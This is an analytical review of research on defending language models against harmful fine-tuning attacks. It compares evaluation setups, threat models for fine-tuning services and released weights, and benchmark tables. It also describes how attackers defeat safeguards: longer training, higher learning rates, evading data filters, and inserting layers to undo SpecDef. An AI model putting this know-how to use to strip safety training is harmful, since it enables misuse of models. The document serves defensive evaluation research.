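| *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* | 64 BeaverTails questions | Score from a small text classifier | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, to detect collapse |

A harmful score near 50% has a sampling error of about ±12 points with 64 questions and ±3 with 1,000. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which combines Vaccine with Booster, used only ten prompts. After the attack, Booster alone refused 50% of them and the combination 20%, a difference of three answers. The combination nevertheless scored better on OpenAI's moderation tool, so the ranking of the two defenses depended on the measure.

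*Panacea* shows the same disagreement in a much larger test, with results on BeaverTails prompts and on AdvBench, apparently for the same fine-tuned models. With 10% harmful data, Vaccine lowered the harmful score on BeaverTails from 45.8 without a defense to 25.4, but raised it on AdvBench from 17.7 to 49.6. A paper that used only one of these prompt sets would have presented Vaccine as either a fairly good defense or a harmful one, depending on which set it used.

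Papers can use the same name for different measures. Entesari and Fazlyab define their harmful score as the share of prompts whose highest estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.4, rather than the share of flagged answers. They also report the 90th percentile of that probability across prompts, because they care about a model's worst answers as well as its typical ones. This may well be a better measure, but its values cannot be compared directly with *Booster*'s.

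### What a reader can compare

Most of these papers use mixed training data, the same two scores and small models. None of the defense experiments described here uses a model with more than 9 billion parameters. This shared design lets readers compare defenses within a single table, where the model, the attack and the test stay fixed.

The shared setup does not make results comparable between papers. On GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues report a harmful score of 1.2 for their defense with 20% harmful data, and *Panacea* reports 20.1 for its own with 10%. These scores don't show which defense is better, because the undefended models scored 23.9 and 45.8 respectively, so the attack with fewer harmful examples did more damage. Dividing each score by its baseline does not solve the problem, because the share of harmful answers that a defense removes can fall as the attack gets stronger, as it did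 for Booster.

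## The case for the setup as a test of fine-tuning services

The mixed-data experiment was first designed to imitate a commercial product. Huang and colleagues introduced it in the Vaccine paper in February 2024. They present the problem as one that fine-tuning services face, and cite OpenAI's fine-tuning API, through which customers submit training jobs. The papers on Lisa and Booster and the survey cite the same product. Many settings that look arbitrary in a results table make sense as guesses about how such a service works.

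### How the design developed

In most of their 2023 attacks, Qi and colleagues used uploads that were either wholly harmful or free of harmful content. Huang and colleagues modeled uploads that mixed the two, with defaults of $p = 0.1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, and Booster kept both values. The learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and the 20 passes over SST-2 also come from the Vaccine paper. Other settings have changed since Vaccine, which used batches of five, LoRA at rank 8, 500 harmful test prompts, and 50 passes over 5,000 examples for GSM8K.

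The first version of the setup was not very sensitive to harmful data. After training on film reviews alone, the SFT baseline gave harmful answers to 48.6% of the test prompts, and replacing 100 of the reviews with harmful examples raised this only to 55.2%. Vaccine scored 42.4% and 48.2%, so its lead was nearly as large without harmful data as with it. In the Booster experiment, the same replacement raised the baseline's score from 1.3% to 33.7%. Huang and colleagues had by then switched to an enriched set of safe answers, which probably explains much of the difference. The Booster experiment is a far better test of the scenario that the first version was meant to test.

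In May 2024, Huang and colleagues reported in Lisa that 5% harmful data raised the harmful score by more than 15 points. Because Lisa adds work to every customer's job, they also tested how much a provider could reduce safety training. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 46.0 when 500 of every 1,000 training steps used alignment data, 46.4 with 300 steps, 48.4 with 100, and 51.6 with none. They added Lisa's distance penalty to try to keep more of the protection with fewer alignment steps.

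### Who controls what

In their survey, Huang and colleagues turned these assumptions into an explicit threat model (a description of what an attacker wants and can do). They assume the customer controls only the uploaded data. The provider chooses the training algorithm, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. It may filter or alter the upload, and it runs the finished model on its own servers.

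The case for the setup rests mainly on this division of control. A defense that would fail at ten times the learning rate can still be adequate, because the attacker cannot choose the learning rate. The defense should be tested at the rate the provider would use, and passing that test is enough.

The threat model allows for two kinds of customer. A careless customer collects harmful examples along with ordinary business data because it doesn't or can't check for them. Huang and colleagues think this is the more common case. A malicious customer poisons the model to get the provider into trouble. Because the harmful answers come from the provider's servers, the provider can't easily deny liability, and might even have to close the service. Huang and colleagues cite SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as an example of legislation that could create such liability, though the governor vetoed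 it in September 2024.

The threat model applies whether the attacker wants to frame the provider or, like some customers, wants the harmful answers for themselves. The second motive is simpler, and the first seems far-fetched by comparison. In both cases, the attacker can alter the training data but can't control the training run.

### Why the settings follow

A mixture of ordinary and harmful data is plausible for both careless customers, whose data is mostly ordinary, and malicious ones, who have a reason to hide the harmful part. A provider that checked only performance on the customer's own task would miss the harm. In the Vaccine experiment, the baseline's accuracy on SST-2 stayed between 94.2% and 94.8% at every harmful ratio from 0 to 0.2, while its harmful score climbed from 48.6 to 60.0.

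The argument for testing with a low ratio of harmful data is that a provider's ordinary screening can identify uploads with a high ratio more easily, so such uploads are less common. Huang and colleagues made this argument when they acknowledged that Vaccine's lead over the baseline shrank from 9.8 points with 5% harmful data to 3.4 points with 20%.

The setup includes a benign task because customers pay for a model that can do their task. In the survey, Huang and colleagues adopt two conditions for a successful defense from Rosati and colleagues. Resistance, measured by harmful score, means that the model stays safe after enough fine-tuning steps. Stability, measured by fine-tune accuracy, means that the model learns the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defense.

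An older method called EWC shows why the second number matters. Researchers developed it to stop networks from forgetting earlier training, and it works by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for that training. The Vaccine paper includes it as a comparison. On GSM8K, the figures were:

| | Harmful score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| Vaccine | 65.0 | 22.4 |
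| EWC | 51.4 | 5.8 |

EWC has by far the best harmful score of the three, but it achieves this by preventing the model from learning much.

Huang and colleagues have given two reasons for using LoRA. In the Vaccine paper, they used it because their computing resources were limited. In their survey, they argue that it also suits a large service, because it trains quickly and each customer's added matrices are small. In the same survey, they rank LoRA last, behind full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, for any researcher who has the resources for the alternatives. The commercial argument is still reasonable, and they also justify the modest learning rate by what a provider would prefer.

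Cost also explains why so many of these defenses act at the alignment stage, where the provider pays only once. Vaccine roughly doubles the time for each alignment step on Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds. In the survey, Huang and colleagues reject the alternative of repeating the safety training after each customer's job because it is too expensive and could undo some of the customization the customer paid for.

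### Can the provider separate the harmful examples?

Everything above assumes that harmful examples reach the training run. Huang and colleagues call the harmful and benign data "inseparable" in the Booster paper, but in the Lisa paper they say only that the two are not easy to separate.

Even the cautious version is hard to accept for SST-2, because the benign answers are one word long and the harmful ones are usually far longer, so a provider could find nearly all of the harmful examples by length. Separating them would be harder with GSM8K, and harder still with AlpacaEval, whose open-ended requests and long answers look more like the harmful examples. AlpacaEval is the most realistic of the four benign tasks in this respect, and Booster helped least on it.

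A provider could also use a classifier. For the survey, Huang and colleagues measured how well the BeaverTails moderation model would work as a filter. It missed 7.71% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of the harmless ones. They conclude that simple filtering is not enough, which is true if the goal is to remove every harmful example. But the same error rates do a lot of damage to the standard attack. Applied to the default upload, they imply the following:

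- About 8 of the 100 harmful examples would get through, along with 867 of the 900 benign ones. The harmful ratio would fall from 10% to just under 1%.
- For 10% of the data to be harmful after filtering, about 58% of the original upload would have to be harmful.
- The filter would flag about 125 of the 1,000 examples, compared with about 36 in a clean upload, so the provider could also tell that something was wrong with the upload as a whole.

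These figures depend on the error rates carrying over to this data. The filter would probably raise fewer false alarms on film reviews, making the attack even easier to spot.

Harmful ratios between 0 and 5% may matter most for a service that screens uploads, but neither paper's main results show much about a ratio of 1%. The Booster table has no column between 0 and 5%. The Vaccine table has a 1% column, where the baseline's harmful score is 49.8, against 48.6 with no harmful data. That difference is well within the sampling error for 500 prompts, but small effects are hard to detect when the baseline starts near 50%.

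Huang, the lead author of the setup, has conceded part of this point. Huang's research proposal, *Responsible Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, says the inseparability assumption "may not be true" for harmful fine-tuning, because a filter can remove much of the harmful data. Researchers have since found ways to get harmful training data past such filters, though Huang writes that these attacks remain weaker than the original attack with no filter.

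The assumption is defensible if $p$ is the share of harmful examples that remains after screening. A ratio of 10% then represents either a customer skilled at evading the filter or a filter much worse than the one in the survey. For a careless customer of a service with a working filter, the columns at 5% and below are more relevant. This reading also resolves a tension in the original argument, which relies on screening to rule out high ratios but then treats the remaining harmful data as impossible to find.

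### Why services and not released weights

In the survey's question-and-answer appendix for researchers new to the field, Huang and colleagues argue for studying fine-tuning services instead of users who fine-tune a model themselves. Their reasons concern responsibility and difficulty.

The argument about responsibility is that people who train and host their own copy of a model are attacking their own property. If they do it by accident, the company that released the model is not clearly responsible for what the altered copy produces. If they do it on purpose, Huang and colleagues find the motive puzzling, though elsewhere in the survey they suggest that such a user might want to blame the company for weak safety training.

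This argument is weak as an account of the danger. Someone who wants help with a crime has an obvious reason to remove a model's refusals, and the harm to a victim is the same no matter whose computer runs the model. The argument works only as a point about who gets sued. Companies have good reason to care about that, which explains why the setup looks the way it does, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to worry less about released weights.

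The argument about difficulty is better. Users who control the training can keep taking optimizer steps until the safeguard fails. Huang and colleagues add an extreme example, in which a user gets an unsafe model elsewhere and falsely claims to have made it by fine-tuning the released one. No defense could prevent that false claim, but this has no bearing on whether a safeguard can survive training.

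In a second appendix, they compare what attackers and defenders control in several scenarios. When weights are released, the defender controls only the original safety alignment. They write that they are "pessimistic" about defense in this case, because the model has already learned from a huge amount of internet text, much of it possibly harmful, and fine-tuning only has to recover that knowledge.

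The researchers most responsible for the standard setup do not claim that it shows durability against a user who controls the training, and they doubt that anyone can provide such durability. It would be unfair to criticize Booster for lacking it, because its developers had excluded that goal.

Still, a reader could easily take a good score for an alignment-stage defense as evidence that it would protect released weights too, since the defense is built into the weights and stays with the model after release. The Booster paper doesn't fully guard against this reading. It mentions that other researchers had broken TAR and RepNoise, describes the failures as "corner attack cases", and argues that work on alignment-stage defenses should continue. A learning rate that a provider never uses is a corner case for the provider, but it is an ordinary choice for someone who has downloaded the weights.

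### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

OpenAI has almost closed the fine-tuning service that the setup imitates. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on May 7, 2026 from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023.

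Even this service never quite matched the threat model, in which customers have no say over how the provider trains. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference lists three settings that customers can change: the number of passes over the data (1 to 50), the batch size (1 to 256), and a learning-rate multiplier (above zero, with no stated maximum). OpenAI picks all three if the customer doesn't. Changing them is normal, since OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* guide advises customers to raise the multiplier if the model does not seem to be converging.

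The limits allow much longer training than the standard attack, which takes 2,000 optimizer steps. With the same 1,000 examples, a customer of OpenAI could ask for 50 passes in batches of one, which comes to 50,000 steps. Customers can't set the learning rate directly, but they can raise it with the multiplier, which scales a rate OpenAI has chosen. In the setup's defense, a provider can narrow these limits whenever it likes, and one that relied on a defense like Booster would have good reason to. But to choose the new limits, it would need to know at which settings the defense stops working, and it can't learn that from a test at a single learning rate.

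Other services give customers much more control. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines released a training service called Tinker (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). According to the *Tinker* documentation, customers write the training loop and the loss function on their own computers, and the company runs the computation on its hardware.

| | Survey's threat model | OpenAI's API | Tinker |
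|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's own aligned model | OpenAI's closed models | Open-weight models, from 1 billion to over 1 trillion parameters |
| Who sets the learning rate and passes | Provider | Customer, within limits | Customer |
| Who writes the training algorithm | Provider | OpenAI, which offers three methods | Customer, using LoRA only |
| Where the finished model runs | Provider's servers | OpenAI's servers | Anywhere, because customers can download the weights |

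The standard setup covers only supervised fine-tuning, which is one of OpenAI's three fine-tuning methods. The other two are training on pairs of better and worse answers and reinforcement learning from a grader's scores.

Tinker is evidence for the assumption that a commercial service would use LoRA, but against most of the setup's other assumptions. To use Lisa on Tinker, Thinking Machines would have to insert its own training steps into the customer's loop, but it promises to carry out exactly the computation that the customer specifies. Booster or Vaccine could help only if the developer of the open-weight model had applied it before release. A malicious Tinker customer is therefore in nearly the same position as someone who downloads the weights and trains them at home, except that Tinker limits training to LoRA and the company could inspect the data that passes through its machines.

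Fireworks AI offers a service similar to Tinker. Its *Core concepts* page explains how customers can supply their own loss function and apply each weight update themselves. The sample code uses a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, the same as in the standard experiment, but customers can change it because it is set in their own script.

More traditional fine-tuning services remain. Tessl, a company that sells tools to software developers, wrote on its blog after OpenAI's announcement that businesses could still get managed fine-tuning of Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. A vendor's blog is weaker evidence than the providers' own documentation would be.

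As of March 2025, for example, Microsoft's Azure cloud automatically checked every customer's training data for harmful content. If it found any above a set severity level, the whole fine-tuning job failed, and the customer was not charged and received a message naming the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If the job succeeded, Microsoft tested the finished model for harmful answers before making it available for deployment.

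On a service like this, a careless customer with a hundred obviously harmful examples would get an error message and could remove them. Harmful data would reach the training run only if the filter missed it, by accident or because someone had disguised it. The test after training would be a second chance to catch the problem, and it should easily detect a model that answered a third of harmful prompts, like the undefended baseline in the Booster experiment. A defense would still be useful to such a provider, partly because fewer honest customers would pay for a training run and end up with a model that failed the final check, a commercial benefit that the papers don't mention.

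## The case that the setup cannot show durability

A safeguard is durable if it still holds when an attacker who has the weights trains with settings and a budget of their own choice. Critics of the standard experiment argue that no score from it can show durability, because the experiment fixes the settings and budget that such an attacker would choose. Huang and colleagues would probably agree, since they leave released weights out of their threat model. But RepNoise and TAR are meant to protect released weights, so readers need to know what a good score would have to show for that purpose.

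### What durability requires

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a successful defense when the defender does not control the fine-tuning. The attacker has a budget of training steps that is too small to train a comparable model from scratch. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, $H$, and its highest acceptable value, $\phi$.

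A model has strong resistance if $H(w_t) \le \phi$ for every number of training steps $t$, so even an unlimited budget doesn't help the attacker. It has weak resistance if the attacker can push $H$ above $\phi$, but only after some minimum number of steps, which the defender tries to make larger than the attacker's budget.

| Condition | What it requires | What the standard experiment measures |
|---|---|---|
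| Resistance | Harmfulness stays below the threshold, always or for long enough | Harmful score after one fixed training run |
| Stability | Before any fine-tuning, the defended model does harmless tasks about as well as the original | Neither of the two scores |
| Generalization | Resistance extends to harmful data that the defender did not have, from the same domain or a different one | Resistance to unseen examples from the same dataset |
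| Trainability (optional) | The model learns a harmless task in about as many steps as an undefended one | Fine-tune accuracy |

The survey by Huang and colleagues keeps only resistance and stability, and it defines stability by performance on the customer's task after fine-tuning, which is closer to the original condition of trainability. This leaves a gap for released weights. Many people will use the model without fine-tuning it, and accuracy on film reviews after 2,000 steps of training on film reviews is weak evidence of whether the defense damaged the model's other abilities.

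Resistance is harder to show. A run of 2,000 steps can show weak resistance up to 2,000 steps, with the data and learning rate used. No finite experiment can show strong resistance, so this limit is not specific to the standard setup, but an experiment can still test a wider range of attacks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends sweeping the learning rate from a value too low for any learning to one high enough to ruin the model, with as many examples and passes over the data as possible. It also asks developers to try attacks designed by someone who knows how the defense works.

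Whether a defense passes also depends on the threshold. Rosati and colleagues suggest using the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. They mention a weaker test, in which the defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended one after a successful attack, but they don't think passing it should count as an actual defense. The main comparison in the *Booster* table, 8.3 against 33.7, uses the weaker test. Booster would fail the stricter one at the default setting, since the undefended model scored only 1.3 after training on reviews alone, though a provider might still find the reduction to 8.3 very useful.

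### The attacker moves second

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, base their criticism on the order of events. The defender publishes a fixed set of weights. The attacker then examines those weights and chooses the data, the training objective, the optimizer, the learning rate and how long to train. A defender can train longer before release, but the attacker sees the result before deciding how long to train. The defender also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. An attacker whose first attempt fails can go back to the original weights and try again.

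In a fine-tuning service the order is partly reversed, because the provider decides how to train after the customer has uploaded the data. The standard experiment copies this arrangement, so it varies only the data and fixes most of the other choices that an attacker with the weights could make.

Hossain and colleagues start from the opposite assumption in *TAMPERBENCH*. Their attacker has full access to the weights, and they look for the greatest damage across a range of attacks and settings. The one restriction they add on the attacker is that the attacked model must keep its general abilities. They found that without this restriction, an attack can produce a model that complies with harmful requests but is too degraded to give much practical help.

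### Doubling the attack

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into the same problem earlier. In their setting, an attacker alters an image slightly, over many small gradient steps, until the classifier gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends doubling the number of steps in any such attack to see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack was too short to test the defense. The paper adds that there are "few reasonable threat models" in which an attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

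The default *Booster* attack fails this check. The undefended model's harmful score still seemed to be rising at 2,000 steps, so the attack had not reached its full effect. Booster's curve was nearly flat, which is encouraging, but a defense that only delays the attack would also produce a flat curve at first. Stage two took about six minutes, so running ten times as many steps would take only about an hour.

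The rule needs some adjustment for fine-tuning. Attacks on images usually limit how far the image may change, so a longer attack eventually stops improving. Fine-tuning has no such limit. In the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues report that even a randomly initialized language model, which has no harmful knowledge to recover, starts to mimic harmful text when fine-tuned on enough examples. If a model with no harmful knowledge can fail the test, then any model that can still learn may be unable to show strong resistance as measured by a harmfulness classifier.

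Carlini and colleagues say that an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed eventually, so researchers should report how much distortion it needs instead of how often it succeeds. For fine-tuning, the equivalent is the amount of training needed to reach a given harmful score, or a curve of harmful scores as the training budget grows. They also warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. Failing the doubling check shows that a test was too short, but it doesn't show that the defense is bad.

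### Four templates for a defense

Zloczower and colleagues also give a reason to expect failure beyond the tested budget. They examined fifteen defenses, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorted the training objectives into four templates. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss, $a(w) = f(w) + c(w)$. Here $f$ is again the loss on safe answers to harmful questions, and $c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. (They write that every defense in the group includes $c$. That isn't quite true of Booster as its developers describe it, since its alignment data contains only harmful questions.)

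#### A bounded perturbation

Six of the fifteen defenses train the model to stay aligned while something disturbs it:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} a(w+\delta) + \lambda c(w)$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the allowed disturbances. Training finds the disturbance $\delta$ that harms alignment most and adjusts the weights to keep the model aligned despite it. The weighting $\lambda$ sets how much the undisturbed model's ordinary abilities count. In Vaccine, $\delta$ is a change to the embeddings within a fixed bound; in other defenses it is a change to the weights.

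This objective does not cover disturbances outside $\Delta$, and an attacker can push the model outside it by training for more steps. With AdamW, an ordinary step changes each trained parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. The standard attack, 2,000 steps at $1 \times 10^{-5}$, can therefore move a parameter by up to about 0.02. Ten times as many steps at ten times the learning rate could move it by up to about 2.

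#### Removing harmful information

RepNoise is the clearest example of the next template:

$$a(w) - \beta h(w) + \alpha R(w)$$

Subtracting the harmful loss $h$ rewards the model for assigning low probability to harmful answers. The term $R$ penalizes useful structure in the model's internal representations of harmful text (in RepNoise, their distance from random noise), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weighting coefficients. This objective is limited because it acts on what the model represents at release, whereas an attack trains the model further.

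*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example of a model whose output carries no information about the correct answer, but which becomes perfect after one gradient step. The model has one weight, $v$, and outputs $vX$, where the input $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ and the correct answer is $X$ itself. The developer releases it with $v = 0$, so it outputs zero for every input. The squared-error loss is $\frac{1}{2}(v-1)^2$, whose gradient at $v=0$ is $-1$, so one gradient step of size 1 gives $v = 1$, and the model then answers every input correctly.

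They also show that the speed of recovery can change while the model's behavior stays the same. In a transformer's attention layers, multiplying the query weights by some number and dividing the key weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged but alters the effect of each training step. They rescaled BERT-Tiny, a small language model, in this way after training it to lose a skill. In one paired run, the rescaling cut recovery from 280 training steps to 25.

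A larger test used two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of them pretrained on text with harmful material filtered out. The attacker trained each for 293 steps on questions about dangerous biology. On those questions, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy in its original form and 69.3% after being rescaled to learn faster, while the unfiltered model reached 68.9% in its original form. Rosati and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering may give little or no resistance once rescaling is taken into account. The results don't fully support that, because the rescaled filtered model still scored lower on questions held out from training (54.0% against 60.0%), and both comparisons use an unfiltered model that was not rescaled. They conclude more cautiously that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery, though it may still be useful.

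#### A short simulated attack

Booster, TAR and several others belong to a template in which the developer simulates an attack and penalizes what it achieves:

$$a(w) + \lambda R(w'), \qquad w' = \text{SimAttack}(w)$$

The penalty $R$ can measure any property of the attacked model $w'$ that the defender wants to prevent. Booster penalizes the drop in harmful loss. CTRAP also simulates one harmful training step, but it tries to make the attack ruin the model. It trains the weights so that after the simulated step the model answers ordinary dialogue with a fixed error message.

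Even TAR simulates only a limited number of attack steps, whereas a real attack can run for thousands of steps and may use different data or a different optimizer. The objective does not account for what happens after the simulation ends.

#### Coupling harm to damage

The remaining template ties progress on harmful answers to a loss of general ability, without simulating an attack:

$$a(w) + K(w)$$

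Here $K$ is low when learning harmful answers would damage ordinary performance. A defense called SEAM does this by training the gradients of the two losses to oppose each other. To see why that should work, consider an attacker's small step of size $\eta$ down the harmful loss. It changes the ordinary loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla c(w) \cdot \nabla h(w)$$

If the gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, the whole expression is positive, and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks.

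The gradients are opposed near the released weights, but they change as the weights move, and SEAM cannot keep them opposed once the attacker controls the training. The attacker can also repair the damage by adding ordinary examples to the training data, and the benign half of the standard mixture might do the same by accident.

#### How strong the argument is

The listed templates overlap. A simulated step of fixed length, like Booster's, is a bounded disturbance, and the paper places AntiDote, a defense that trains against generated LoRA attacks, under one template in its table and another in its text. This overlap barely weakens the argument, which requires only that each objective describe a limited attacker.

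The argument is weakest where it infers limited protection from a limited objective. Every training objective covers a finite set of cases, and neural networks often generalize well beyond them. Ordinary safety training covers a few thousand harmful questions and produces a model that refuses many others. Booster's protection likewise lasted well beyond the single step in its objective. The templates therefore show that a developer has no guarantee outside the region the formula covers, but not where protection stops.

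### A limit on slowing the attacker down

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* offers a proof, though for a narrower group of methods, those that defend a model by making fine-tuning slow. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss, so a defender who raises the curvature forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

The paper's own defense, SpecDef, does this directly. It selects a few layers and multiplies the largest singular values of their weight matrices by a large number. These values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in its main directions. SpecDef then inserts extra layers that reverse the added stretching, so the model's answers stay the same. With a large enough multiplier, ordinary fine-tuning wrecked the model at every learning rate tested.

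Two theorems limit this approach. Theorem 7 applies to feed-forward networks with bounded inputs, whose activation functions (and their first two derivatives, where these exist) magnify differences very little if at all. In such networks, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the largest curvature without bound while leaving the model's outputs nearly unchanged.

Theorem 8 bounds the number of layers an attacker needs to add to reverse such a change. Suppose the network has $n$ layers and the largest singular value in any of them is $M$. An attacker can reduce the largest value to $M^{1/k}$ by inserting at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. This works because one stretch by a factor of a million is the same as three successive stretches by a factor of 100. In that case $k = 3$, and the attacker needs at most two extra layers for each original one. If the defender squares $M$, from a million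 to a trillion, the attacker only has to double $k$ to bring the largest value back to 100.

In a test on a chat model with 360 million parameters, ten fine-tuning steps were enough to remove the safeguard without SpecDef. When SpecDef stretched every layer by a factor of 100,000, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger before fine-tuning worked again, and about ten times larger when the factor was ten million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These are real increases, but many people have the computing resources to handle them.

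Theorem 8 is about singular values, and the evidence that training becomes fast again when they fall comes from these experiments. Extending the result to transformers requires further technical assumptions. The paper also claims that the attack applies to any method that works by maximizing the time harmful training takes. It supports this partly by reviewing alternatives, such as trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum, which it describes as rare and very hard to find. This argument is reasonable, but it is not a proof about all defenses.

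Booster flattens the harmful loss, whereas SpecDef makes it more sharply curved. The paper argues that flattening fails because low curvature lets the attacker take larger steps safely, so a higher learning rate can make up for the weak gradient. SpecDef would do badly in the standard experiment for a reason unrelated to durability. It blocks harmless training along with harmful training, so the customer's model would never learn its task.

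### How soon, and for whom

Critics predict that protection will erode under continued training. When Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses, harmfulness rose in every run, although one defense kept it low throughout on one model. But the prediction would hold whether a safeguard failed after ten extra minutes of training or ten extra months.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* shows how hard it is to get a date from theory. Its defense, BECON, flattens the harmful loss much as Booster does and also increases $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The paper proves a lower limit on how much harmful loss remains above its minimum $h^*$ after $t$ steps. For all but very small learning rates, and with $\kappa$ above 2, the limit has the form

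$$h(w_t) - h^* \ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3t}\big(h(w_0)-h^*\big) - G_t$$

where $G_t$ grows with the learning rate and with the gradients the attacker meets on the way. If $\kappa$ were 1,000, the first term would halve about every 230 steps, and after 2,000 steps less than 0.3% of it would be left, even before subtracting $G_t$. The guarantee therefore runs out whether or not the protection does. It also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction and that each step uses all the data, neither of which is true of real fine-tuning.

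The paper's experiments are more informative. The team attacked defended Llama-2-7B models with harmful data alone and measured the harmful score after different numbers of passes:

| Passes over the data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

All three defenses end with nearly the same result, as the critics would expect, but some take much longer to get there. TAR had mostly failed by the first measurement. BECON was by far the best after five passes, but RepNoise was better after 20. Testing at only one of these budgets would not show how long each defense delays harmful fine-tuning or which delays it longer. The paper concludes that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

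Delaying the removal of safeguards can be worthwhile because the people who might remove them differ in skill and motive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* makes a similar distinction between preventing accidents and stopping adversaries. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model for an honest purpose will stop once it has learned the task, so a safeguard that lasts until then is sufficient, even if it would have failed at ten times that training budget.

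The value of a delay against a determined attacker depends on how hard it is to wait out. If removing a safeguard takes six minutes, a defense that makes removal take a hundred times longer adds about ten hours on the same hardware. The paper on convergence-rate control concedes that even requiring a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a state seeking help with weapons.

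Anyone who removes a safeguard can publish the altered weights, so one attacker may spare everyone else the work of removing it. The person who removes it may not intend harm. Rosati and colleagues included trainability among their conditions because a defense that also blocks harmless fine-tuning gives ordinary developers a reason to undo it. Weak resistance is therefore most useful when few people want to remove the safeguard and those who do keep the result to themselves.

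## How long and how hard the attacker trains

The value of a delay depends on how much training an attacker can do, so this is the first point on which the two sides disagree. In the *Booster* experiment, the attack is small compared with the training that prepares the model for it.

| | Provider, aligning with Booster | Fine-tuning on the customer's upload |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | 10,000 | 2,000 |
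| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Steps × learning rate | 5 | 0.02 |
| Distinct harmful examples | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmful examples processed, counting repeats | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Training time | 1.86 hours | 0.10 hours |

The number of steps times the learning rate roughly limits how far AdamW can move a parameter, and this product is 250 times as large for the provider as for the attacker. Entesari and Fazlyab reuse these learning rates and hold each constant for the whole run, so the same calculation applies to their experiments.

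This imbalance is fair in itself, because a developer aligns a model once and has every reason to do it thoroughly. The gap in the number of harmful examples also matters less than it seems. Huang and colleagues repeated the Booster alignment with fewer harmful examples and found that 50 worked about as well as 5,000, with harmful scores after the attack of 5.1 and 4.0 respectively. With only 20, the defense failed and the score was 54.0.

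The number of safe examples matters more. When the team aligned with 500 of them instead of 5,000, Booster's harmful score after the default attack was 26.6, compared with 8.3 in the main experiment. If the number of passes stayed at 20, this change also cut the alignment from 10,000 steps to 1,000. Booster's protection therefore seems to depend on a long alignment run. Critics object that the attacker trains for only six minutes, although an attacker who holds the weights could continue for longer.

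### Why the learning rate is so low

Huang and colleagues write in their survey that they chose a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ partly because fine-tuning at this rate "will not significantly increase the harmful score". Testing how much a defense can withstand would normally require a stronger attack.

The reply is that a sensible provider would choose the lowest learning rate at which customers' models still learn their tasks. This assumes that a rate as low as $1 \times 10^{-5}$ is good enough for customers, which Huang's own group has disputed. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) report that Vaccine, RepNoise and Lisa all fail at a large learning rate or with many passes over the data. They call such settings "necessary to guarantee finetune performance", and so argue for repairing the model after fine-tuning instead. They tested with 20 passes over 5,000 examples,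 of which 20% were harmful and the rest came from GSM8K.

| Learning rate | SFT: harmful score | SFT: accuracy | Vaccine: harmful score | Vaccine: accuracy | Lisa: harmful score | Lisa: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 52.8 | 4.3 | 46.5 | 1.8 | 52.3 | 4.0 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 70.3 | 14.0 | 66.0 | 10.9 | 55.0 | 5.7 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 80.1 | 23.1 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 64.4 | 13.6 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 77.8 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 24.2 | 73.2 | 21.9 |
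| $10^{-3}$ | 79.8 | 23.3 | 77.5 | 25.8 | 77.3 | 24.7 |

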